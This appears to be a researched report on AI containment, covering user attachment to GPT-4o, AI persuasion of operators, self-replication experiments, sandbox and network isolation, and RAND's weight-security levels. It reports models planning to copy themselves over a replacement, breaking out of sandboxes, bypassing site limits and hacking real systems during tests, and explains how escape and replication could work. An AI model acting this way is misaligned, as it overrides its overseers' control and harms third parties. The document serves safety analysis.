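The clearest evidence that people become attached to AI systems is how users reacted when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users who had treated GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist called its successors cold and soulless. The backlash led OpenAI to temporarily restore the old model for paying users. Early in 2026 the company announced that it would end other software's access to GPT-4o that February, and users campaigned against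 its removal under the hashtag #keep4o.

Many users who objected to losing GPT-4o wrote as if someone had died. One user, quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), called the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning. Others made more ordinary complaints, such as that the new model reasoned badly. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted some 57,000 posts from the campaign by theme. About 15% described experiences with the model, 11% concerned the campaign itself, and 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. The posts show how strongly some people felt, but they can't tell us how common those feelings were, because users who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to join in.

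Nobody had planned this reaction, and it interfered with OpenAI's own decision. This matters for the idea that people can always unplug an AI, because a company may hesitate to switch off something its customers love. The reaction also shows the limits of such attachment, since OpenAI brought the model back only temporarily. Campaigning openly for a product is also very different from breaking a rule for it.

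Research on emotional reliance is harder to interpret than research on persuasion, because researchers can't assign people to years of companionship. The best short experiment was a four-week randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, summarized in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026). Emotional dependence varied with the kind of conversation and whether the chatbot used text or voice, and people who initially trusted the chatbot more became more dependent. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) of the UK's AI Security Institute reported a pattern resembling addiction, in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Attachment was strongest when the AI tried moderately hard to form a relationship.

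*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because heavy users spent less time with other people. That explanation may be right, but unhappy people may also turn to chatbots, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey.

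Some companies encourage attachment on purpose. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps. When users tried to say goodbye, five of the apps sent emotionally manipulative messages, such as ones that made users feel guilty. These messages significantly increased how long people kept talking.

### Getting someone to break a rule

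There is much less research on whether an AI can talk someone into breaking a rule. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) compared AI-generated with human-written advice in an experiment where people could earn more by lying. Advice that encouraged lying made people less honest, whether it came from an AI or a person. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence, but the people who lied earned more by following the advice and had not been trained to resist it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people asked for more cheating when they could hand a task to an AI without spelling out what it should do. The AI in that study made cheating easier but did not talk people into it.

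None of the large experiments resembles the situation of an operator who looks after an AI on an isolated computer and has orders never to connect it to a network. The operator knows that the AI may try to get connected, has colleagues to consult, and could be fired for giving in. Participants in the experiments had no duty to resist and faced little or no consequence for giving in. In some role-plays, a person pretends to be an AI and tries to talk a guard into releasing it, but both players are human.

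Preparation probably helps people resist persuasion by an AI. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a short exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. Afterwards, their odds of giving in to a persuasive AI were 42% lower than those of a comparison group. Knowing that they are talking to an AI may not help people resist. In experiments described in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

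An operator could also make the AI write less. When the AI in the debating experiments was limited to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over the coached debaters but was still as persuasive as they were.

The experiments may understate the danger in other ways. They report average effects, but an AI trying to get out needs to persuade only one operator once. An operator might also work with the same AI every day for months and come to trust it, whereas most participants talked to a stranger for about ten minutes. Requiring two people to approve any new connection would help with both problems, unless the AI can talk to both of them.

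## Can an AI system copy itself to other computers?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that an AI system could potentially copy itself to any number of other computers, as long as it had access to them. He meant this mainly as a reason to expect machines to overtake people, because copies can pool what each of them learns. But it also weakens the argument that people can always shut an AI down. Requiring two people to approve any new connection, or having someone stand by the power switch, protects one particular computer. Neither helps much if a working copy of the AI is already running somewhere else.

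In laboratory tests, AI systems can do something close to what Bengio described if researchers tell them to and give them poorly protected machines to copy themselves to. There is much less evidence that a system would try this without instructions, or that a copy would last long on machines whose owners didn't want it there.

### Why copies make an AI harder to switch off

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio draws on an overview by Oliver Sourbut to explain why unplugging a dangerous AI could be difficult. The AI might gain power too quickly for people to react, or without their noticing. Software is easy to copy, so spare copies may exist, and the AI might make more itself. People who depend on its services might also resist a shutdown, as GPT-4o's users did when much less was at stake.

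Developers can stop all the copies of a model that they run themselves, because they know where those copies are. Self-replication would add copies in places they don't know about. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that safety experts see this as a key point at which a system could escape human control, because nobody could easily track those copies or shut them off.

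A copy would also escape most containment measures. Cutting the original's internet connection would not affect a copy using someone else's. The people who run the second computer may not know that an AI is on it, so they would have no reason to follow rules about what it may connect to. Finding most of the copies would not be enough, because any that remained could make more.

### What a copy needs

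A copy needs the model's weights, a computer that can run them, and money, an account or some other way to get access to that computer. Because weights do nothing on their own, an AI agent would also have to copy the software around the model. The copy also needs persistence, which means staying in operation despite restarts, unpaid bills and attempts to remove it.

Some models' weights are harder to get than others. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers receive only the output. An agent that runs on Claude can work on a customer's computer while the weights stay in a data center, where neither the agent nor the customer can reach them. Bengio points out that even an air gap is of little use if the code and weights leak or somebody steals them. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, so anyone can download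 them without having to steal them.

The second requirement is a suitable computer, and most computers can't run the largest models at a useful speed. To do so, a computer has to fit the model's weights, which are numbers also called parameters, in its memory. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up about one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing. Many home computers have 16 gigabytes of memory.

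| Parameters | Memory for the weights, at one byte each | Number of 16-gigabyte computers with that much memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 billion | 9 gigabytes | 1 |
| 26 billion | 26 gigabytes | 2 |
| 122 billion | 122 gigabytes | 8 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 gigabytes | 63 |
| 5 trillion | 5,000 gigabytes | 313 |

These figures are rough. Developers often use two bytes per parameter, which doubles the memory needed, and engineers can compress a model to about half a byte per parameter with some loss of quality. Even when compressed, a trillion-parameter model needs far more memory than a home computer has. Nolan reports that some frontier models (the most advanced ones) may have more than 5 trillion parameters. Models of that size have to run in data centers, where their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down.

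### How well AI systems do in tests

RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, separately tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself to other computers. Its 20 tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set up a copy on a new machine and keep their access to it.

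A system that is good at each step may still fail at the whole job, because it would have to complete the steps in sequence without anybody noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance of success at each of four steps, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. It could try again, but each failure would give somebody another chance to spot it. The institute also warns that its tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and it judged in its report that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

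In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard that requires a copy to persist and the model to be able to replicate in different computing environments. They found significant obstacles for all kinds of models, including losing track of earlier information and making poor decisions when several models had to work together.

Another team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole process at once by telling two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to replicate themselves. Freiberger reports in *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate* that the models succeeded in 50% to 90% of trials, and that the researchers described this as crossing a "red line" of AI safety.

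That description makes the result sound more dramatic than it was. The models could read their own files, had suitable hardware and did not have to get past any security. They had to copy themselves to another file system and start the copy, which took about 30 steps of ordinary programming work. The researchers ran only a few trials, but the experiment did show that fairly weak models could handle the technical part without help. Freiberger adds that consumer graphics cards can already run such models. However, the larger of the two has 72 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up more memory than a single consumer card normally has.

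In a harder test, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told AI agents to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the software that made it an agent. Euronews (2026) reported that this was said to be the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication by AI. That claim presumably leaves out Fudan's models because they did not have to break into anything.

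Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the success rate for self-replication rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% across generations of Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% across generations of OpenAI's. However, the researchers had deliberately made the target computers vulnerable, and the test software approved every command automatically.

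### Small models on cheap devices

The largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests had 122 billion parameters, too many to run on a typical home computer. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who both work at Anthropic, examined whether much smaller models could replicate on household devices instead. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they concluded that small models may be months away from being able to do this on products such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes. Such a system would be hard to stop because it would have no central server to turn off.

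In the first test, a small model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of unfamiliar hardware. When earlier copies left information for later ones, the success rate on this kind of setup task rose from 45% in the first generation of copies to as much as 84% in later generations.

Zhou and Freeman then ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. According to Nolan, each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, so the whole set cost about $825 and had 60 gigabytes. The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a reply of 294 words, the average length in the debating experiments, would take roughly 17 minutes, while the AI in those experiments needed less than a second.

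The third experiment, the closest to self-replication, used a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers asked AI models to find the other machines and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete the whole process, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

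The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the limitations Zhou and Freeman acknowledged. The imitation devices did not require a login, so the results are an upper bound on real-world success. The devices were also too small to run the model that directed the copying, which stayed on a separate server. The forecast of "months" assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate and so match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman call this a rough estimate.

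Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux software project, thought the experiment did not support its headline. Nolan quotes his complaint that it "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what Anthropic claimed. Anthropic's test software had started the AI programs, and their instructions explicitly told them to spread. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, instead took the post as a reminder to watch for when models become capable enough.

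Kurtzer is right that nobody in this experiment saw an AI copy itself. GLM-5.2 ran on a central server, and turning that server off would have stopped the spread. This criticism applies more to the headline than to the forecast, which depends on whether a model small enough to run on the devices can learn to do what GLM-5.2 did. The experiment doesn't answer that question, but researchers can check by repeating the test with newer small models.

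### Copying itself and copying another model

In Palisade's tests, the Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights, which were already on the computer where they started. Claude's score therefore measures how well Claude can install a model it has been given. To copy itself, Claude would first have to get its own weights out of a data center that Anthropic guards, which Palisade did not test.

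This is reassuring about guarded models as long as the guarding works, but less so about the dangers of copying in general, because an agent that can't take its own weights could still set up an open-weight model and give it the same instructions. That model would not be a copy of the agent and would probably be less capable, but somebody trying to stop a cyberattack would face much the same problem. As Euronews notes about Palisade's findings, shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if the AI had already put working copies on others.

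### Copying without being told to

In the Fudan, Palisade and Anthropic experiments, researchers told the AI to replicate or spread. The experiments measured ability, and a system that can do something when asked may never do it otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute defines self-replication as a model creating copies of itself without an explicit prompt, and none of the three experiments showed self-replication in that sense. In its own report, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute found no evidence that models had tried to replicate spontaneously.

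The closest thing to a counterexample comes from a test by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems. Bengio described it in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. While working on another task, a model found files saying that a new version would replace it. In its written reasoning, it then planned to copy itself in place of the new version, though nobody had asked it to. Bengio stresses that the situation was ordinary, since developers eventually replace every model. But the researchers had arranged for the model to find the information, and overwriting its successor in a test is far easier than setting up a copy on a stranger's computer and keeping it there.

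In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models broke into real companies' systems in three cases during tests, but did not exfiltrate themselves (copy their own weights out) in any of them. The models were pursuing an assigned goal that did not call for copying themselves, so their behavior is weak evidence of what they would do if they expected someone to shut them down.

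The difference between instructed and unprompted copying matters a great deal for a model that only its developer can run, because the developer can decide not to give the instruction. It matters much less for a downloadable model, since anyone can give the instruction. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards from such models. Live Science's experts were accordingly less worried about an AI getting out of control on its own than about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking.

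### Could a copy survive?

Much of the disagreement is about how long a copy would last, since one that somebody deletes within an hour has little influence. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, thinks people will soon have no way to stop a rogue AI, because it could take its own weights and spread to thousands of computers. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* also quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity expert, who compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly values the research but expects the results to look much less frightening on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring.

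Computing costs strengthen O'Reilly's case. Somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity a model uses for as long as it runs. An AI that rented computers would need a steady income and an account that the provider had no reason to close. If it used other people's computers without permission, it would take memory and processing power that the owners wanted for themselves. RepliBench's results give this argument some support, since they suggest that models are worst at the last stages of replication, which a copy would need in order to survive.

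The sceptics' argument is strongest for the most capable models, which need large amounts of specialized hardware. Most of that hardware belongs to companies that track how customers use it. Household devices get far less attention, but Zhou and Freeman's TV boxes show how little AI such devices can support. For now, a copy could be very capable or could run on machines that hardly anyone monitors, but probably not both. Zhou and Freeman expect that a system spreading through cheap devices would take days to double in number. That would give people some time to react at first, although the devices' owners might never check for it.

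A frontier model may not need to leave its developer's data center to find hardware, because its weights and the chips to run them are already there. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to study how they use unreleased models internally. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, METR's May 2026 report concludes that AI models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments, in which they could operate inside a company in pursuit of goals the company doesn't share. Once somebody found such a deployment, it would be much easier to end than copies scattered around the world, because the developer owns all the machines and can switch them off.

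The sceptics' argument about cost also weakens over time. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the cost of developing a model with any given level of ability has fallen fast. If that continues, a model that fits on an ordinary computer will eventually be able to do what only a data center's model can do today. Zhou and Freeman's forecast is an example of this trend, with GLM-5.2's performance as the target. Falling costs also help defenders, because they can run better models on better hardware to look for intruders. A small copy on somebody's television would face the strongest AI that security companies can buy, much as Lee argued that a rogue AI would face people with their own AI advisers.

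Openly downloadable weights make it harder to control when people gain access to a model that can replicate. In late 2025, the institute put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model becomes able to replicate reliably, an open model with similar abilities may therefore be available in less than a year. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when malicious people can use it. Guarding the best models' weights can provide this buffer, giving owners of vulnerable computers time to secure their machines.

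Bengio would go further and keep the weights and code of powerful general-purpose systems out of open source. He would prefer neutral international organizations to develop them. He concedes that restricting the flow of information would slow research, including research on AI that could help defend against rogue systems. The institute also points to benefits of open models, such as wider innovation and independent scrutiny. Any new restriction would come too late for models that people have already downloaded, such as GLM-5.2. No company can now recall that model or decide which computers it runs on.

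## How is an AI system kept off the internet?

A developer can still restrict the models it runs on its own computers. Computer scientists were studying the underlying problem decades before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can pass information only to the program that called it.

### Lampson's confinement problem

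Suppose a firm runs its payroll through a tax program that someone else wrote. The firm has to give the program its employees' salaries, and it wants the program to return the tax due without sending anything to the program's owner. If the program calculates badly, the firm can see the wrong figures, but it will probably never find out if the program leaks the salaries. Restricting which files the program can open wouldn't prevent a leak, because the firm gave it the salaries deliberately.

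Lampson treated confinement as a constraint imposed on a program from outside while it runs, so the firm doesn't need to know whether the program is honest. Researchers who want to contain AI want the same advantage. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) considers how to build a container for safely testing an AGI with unknown motives and abilities, since such a system might tamper with its tests or talk its developers into doing something dangerous.

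Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop it from leaking information. Lampson rejected this "total isolation" as impractical because programs depend on the operating system for basic services such as opening files. Even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed that a confined program may call another program if that program is also confined or is trusted not to leak. Nobody can confine the operating system, so it has to be trusted.

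The hard part is making an operating system that deserves this trust. Its designers would have to list and block every path through which information could leak, including those not built for communication. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. He still thought a trustworthy operating system was possible, though blocking every path might be expensive. A customer who could accept some leakage might save money by only limiting how much gets through.

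Lampson's rule about calling other programs applies to AI sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's sandboxes carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation, and OpenAI switches off their internet access for some tasks. Those sandboxes could still contact one internal service, from which models installed software packages, and that service was online so that it could download the packages. By Lampson's rule, OpenAI had to be able to trust the service completely, but in 2026 the company's models used flaws in it to reach the internet.

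### Degrees of isolation

AI developers have several options between total isolation and an ordinary internet connection.

| Arrangement | What it permits | What it blocks | What it costs in usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air gap | Work on data that somebody carries in | All network traffic to and from outside systems | Customers and remote staff can't use the system, and people have to carry every update in and every result out |
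| Sandbox with no internet | Running programs and editing files | Connections from the sandbox to outside sites | The agent can't look anything up or install new software |
| Allowlisted services | Contact with the services on the list | Every other address | Somebody has to predict what each task will need |
| Stored copy of the web | Searching and reading saved pages | Contact with the live sites | Pages go out of date, and the agent can't log in or buy anything |
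| Read-only browsing | Reading live pages | Submitting forms, uploading files and paying | The agent can find a product but can't order it |
| Full access | Whatever a person could do online with the same accounts | Only what websites and account limits block | Almost nothing, unless something goes wrong |

The rows run roughly from strictest to loosest, but the order does not hold in every case. A stored copy of the web is on the developer's own machines, so an agent that reads it may have no more contact with the outside than one in an empty offline sandbox, though it has more to read. How strict an allowlist is depends on what its services let an agent do. If the pump supplier's website were the only entry, the greenhouse agent could still spend its owner's money, which read-only browsing would prevent.

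Read-only browsing is difficult to enforce. Software has to send a website a message even to request a page, so the developer needs a reliable way to tell requests that only read something from requests that change something. In October 2026 Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use.

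### The path of one request

Suppose the greenhouse owner asks an AI agent for better watering times. The AI company that hosts the agent gives it an offline sandbox.

1. The owner types the request and uploads a file of humidity readings. The owner's browser sends both over the internet to the company's servers.
2. The servers pass the text to the model. The model writes a proposed action, in this case a short program that averages the readings for each hour.
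3. Software around the model reads the proposal, perhaps checks it for anything forbidden, and passes the program to the sandbox.
4. The sandbox runs the program. If the program tries to download a weather forecast, the connection fails.
5. The averages, or an error message, go back to the model as new text. The model proposes another action or writes its answer, which the servers send to the owner over the internet.

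When a company says that an agent like this has "no internet access", it usually means only that the connection fails in step 4. The servers stay online, because otherwise the owner could not use them. The owner also reads the answer and can still reset the timer.

The model's weights also stay on the servers, outside the sandbox. Blocking the sandbox's connections limits what the model's actions can reach, but it does not protect the weights from someone who breaks into the servers.

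A developer also has to separate sandboxes from its own internal network. An agent that can't open websites might still reach the company's source code or customer records if its sandbox shares a network with them. Anthropic runs its cybersecurity evaluations on dedicated computers with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data.

### Training, testing and everyday use

A developer may keep a model offline at one stage and let it browse freely at another, so anyone who calls a model "offline" needs to specify the stage.

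Much of a language model's training consists of predicting stored text, which requires no live connection. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. Some of these tasks involve looking things up online. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would use a stored version of the web during training instead of the live internet (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). The company cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure (IANS, 2026, *Rogue AI threat*). All three could improve, so the restriction may not be permanent.

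In the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI заявляє, що більше не навчатиме свої моделі штучного інтелекту*, Сизов (2026) says that OpenAI will also use simulated versions of the internet. On September 20, one of its models got online because of a configuration error, and the company paused the training work until the end of the month to design and test new protections. Сизов calls the decision notable because employees of leading AI companies had insisted that offline training was practically impossible.

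The report quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that cutting AI data centers off from the internet would in effect require research teams to move into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. Adler doubted that the added security would be worth it for a company that did this alone. But OpenAI has instead cut off the sandboxes in which its models train. This is much less disruptive because researchers can still work from their offices, so Adler's objection does not apply to what the company announced.

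A network barrier matters more during evaluations, because testers often switch off some of a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. Yet some evaluations require internet access. In a statement about outside testing, OpenAI (2026) explains that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave AI agents live internet access during cybersecurity tests, so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. The institute had to decide whether these benefits were worth the risk. Another tester, the security company Irregular, meant its tests to be offline, but a configuration error left them connected, so it needed a better way to check that its block was working.

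AI companies also use their own models internally, for instance to write code. These agents need some access to company systems to be useful, so the companies combine isolation with supervision. Anthropic restricts its most autonomous internal agents with sandboxes or with automatic checks on their proposed actions. It also uses software to review records of what agents have done, which can catch problems only after they happen.

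Internet access is often part of what customers pay for in public AI products. A model that is evaluated in an offline sandbox can later browse the live web for a customer. Anthropic's released models run with automatic filters that check inputs and outputs and block prohibited activity, such as writing malicious software.

### The rules for outside testers

In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that until then the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the correct configuration of the testing environment. Several evaluations had reached the internet because of an outside tester's mistake.

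By default, cybersecurity evaluations must now run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection allowed is to the model's application programming interface (API), which the test needs to send requests and receive replies because the model is on Anthropic's servers. Testers keep the API's access keys outside the sandbox and must verify the whole setup before every evaluation. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that strays outside its task.

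Testers also have to try to break their own sandbox before the test. They have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. They supervise the attempt closely and run it without an internet connection, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wants testers to confirm that each task has a solution too, because agents that can't complete a task often look for ways around it.

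In prompts, testers should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whether or not there is a connection. But if someone has left a connection open by mistake, the claim is false, and a model relying on it may treat a real company's website as part of the simulation.

A model can ignore its instructions, though. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns testers against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends giving agents few permissions and passwords that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. Anthropic also requires a monitor that watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test. The monitor must alert a person and end the exercise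 if the model goes beyond the agreed limits.

Anthropic follows the same practices. Its automated review of recent evaluations found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's sandboxes to reach outside systems. It did find various configuration errors that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. This is some evidence that checking the settings before each run is worthwhile, even with a well-built sandbox.

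The UK's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after agents with internet access went outside their task and acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its testing by October 1, with stricter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests and a review of how it designs them.

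### Blocking a whole cluster

Restricting one sandbox at a time leaves room for mistakes, so a developer can add a second barrier around a whole cluster, a large group of computers that work together. Anthropic has set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a security effort that began in April 2026. A program can then contact the outside only if someone has explicitly allowed the connection. If an engineer overlooks a new service, it stays offline, whereas it would be online if the clusters allowed traffic by default.

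OpenAI had adopted a similar principle earlier. Dataconomy (2025), citing a Financial Times report, said the company kept proprietary technology on offline computers and had a "deny-by-default" policy, which required explicit authorization for every external connection. How well such a policy works still depends on which exceptions the company grants. A year later, OpenAI's models got online through a service that the company had authorized to download software.

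OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the stricter controls that followed. The company designed them so that a break-in at one sandbox or supporting service would not by itself open a route to the internet or to its other internal networks. This makes it less critical that each service be trustworthy. OpenAI applies its strictest controls to all cybersecurity work and to anything involving Astra, a then-unreleased model that the company thought might have critical hacking abilities.

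OpenAI reported that these controls caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and in August a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

### RAND's security levels for model weights

Sandboxes restrict what a running model can reach, and other measures protect the file that stores its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed five security levels based on interviews with 32 experts. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop and includes the measures from the levels below it. The right-hand column gives examples of measures relevant to isolation.

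| Level | Attackers it should stop | How it restricts the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | The weights stay inside the organization |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers who make opportunistic attacks | Only servers hold the weights, never an employee's own device |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Authorized staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
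| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Storage is isolated, and hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The weights stay on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND's security levels address theft by people, but a network that stops a thief from taking the weights out would also make it hard for a model to copy itself out.

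SL4's limit on how fast data can leave resembles Lampson's less demanding option of accepting a small leak. A 300-word reply takes up about 2 kilobytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte, 500 million times as much. Through a link limited to 10 kilobytes a second, the model could send five such replies every second, but sending a copy of its weights would take more than three years. A service with millions of users needs a much faster link, so the limit protects the weights less. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal use, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

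The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. Opinions on the top levels ranged from the view that SL3's measures would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn SL5 into requirements for data centers, while aiming to keep researchers productive.

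Isolation works better for weights than for the knowledge used to create them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Weights are large files that a company can keep in a few places, but know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

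Even SL5 makes an exception for the copies of the weights that serve users. RAND called for more research into how a company could offer a model to customers and still meet SL5. One suggestion was to build special hardware that holds the weights and lets only a narrow range of requests and replies through.

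## What does cutting internet access prevent?

Cutting an AI agent's internet access slows research and makes the agent less useful. Its defenders' main argument is that, unlike better training or closer supervision, it works without anyone having to predict what the agent will do. A developer who blocks a sandbox's connections stops every email, payment and form that an agent might send from it, including the ones nobody thought of. Two sets of incidents that came to light in 2026 help to test this argument, because the testers had deliberately given AI agents internet access.

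### The case for a blocked connection

Suppose the greenhouse owner gives an agent full internet access and a list of forbidden actions, such as spending more than $200 or watering at night. The agent could still cancel the owner's insurance, which the list doesn't mention. A longer list would leave fewer gaps, but an agent with no internet connection couldn't cancel the insurance even if no list forbade it.

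Cutting internet access also blocks harmful messages regardless of why an agent sends them. An agent might send one because it misread its task, because a criminal told it to, or because training gave it aims its developers didn't want. In each case, the block keeps the message from leaving the sandbox. It protects least against misuse, because a criminal who controls the sandbox can take a harmful program out and run it somewhere else.

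Working out why a model did harm can take a long time. On August 31, a month after reporting that Claude models had broken into companies' systems during tests, Anthropic still didn't know how far the models had understood that they were on the real internet. It suspected motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow goal. Anthropic needed to know which it was to improve its training, but an effective block on internet access would have stopped the break-ins in either case.

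Engineers can also check that a block works by trying to connect to an outside site from inside the sandbox. Nobody has an equally simple test for an AI's intentions, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. However, the connection check covers only the routes that the engineers think to try, and several tests in 2026 were online when the testers believed they were offline.

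Isolation is most valuable when nobody yet knows how a model will behave. Anthropic deliberately trained one model on 80 real training tasks that models could pass by cheating. In later simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack systems belonging to its own company and others. A second language model made up the result of every action, so Anthropic could watch the model carry out long series of harmful actions without putting anyone at risk. None of the several public Anthropic models put through the same simulations behaved as badly.

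Restricting access can also protect the AI. A language model reads both web pages and its user's requests as text, and an attacker can hide instructions in a page for the model to follow. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent that can't open web pages won't find such instructions there, although a file its user uploads could contain some. If an agent in an offline sandbox did follow a hidden instruction to send the user's data to a stranger, the connection would fail.

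### Should containment come before alignment?

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell advised that if superintelligence were only a decade away, people should build an oracle AI and give it no internet access. An oracle AI affects the world only by answering questions, so it would resemble the greenhouse owner's chat window. The time frame matters because engineers already know how to keep a computer offline, but ten years might not be long enough to learn how to give a superintelligence reliably good aims.

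Others go further and want containment to be the main safety strategy for now, whatever the timetable, while alignment research continues. They argue that alignment may take decades and has to be nearly perfect, since a partly aligned AI could still cause a catastrophe. They see containment as a clear engineering goal and argue that even a partial barrier would provide more time.

That comparison slightly understates the value of alignment. A barrier with a single gap may barely delay an AI that finds it. Partial alignment is also useful when individual mistakes are small, because a model that misbehaves half as often does roughly half the damage.

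Critics of containment usually object that a superintelligence would eventually find a flaw in any barrier or talk somebody into letting it out. To guard against persuasion, supporters suggest that staff work in shifts so that nobody spends too long with the AI, and that the AI give its answers in a dry, unpersuasive form. The most convincing suggestion is that the people who talk to the AI should have no power to connect it to the internet. This could work even if the AI wins them over, because it would then have to get them to persuade somebody else.

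Critics also doubt that companies would accept the loss of business. Supporters agree, and say governments would therefore have to require containment, as they require safety measures at nuclear power plants. But AI models are harder to contain than a plant that stays in one place, because a company may run millions of conversations with the same model at once, and anyone can download an open-weight model and put it online. Prioritizing containment is therefore much more practical before a model's release, when its developer still controls every copy and has the most to learn about it.

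### The UK institute's hacking test
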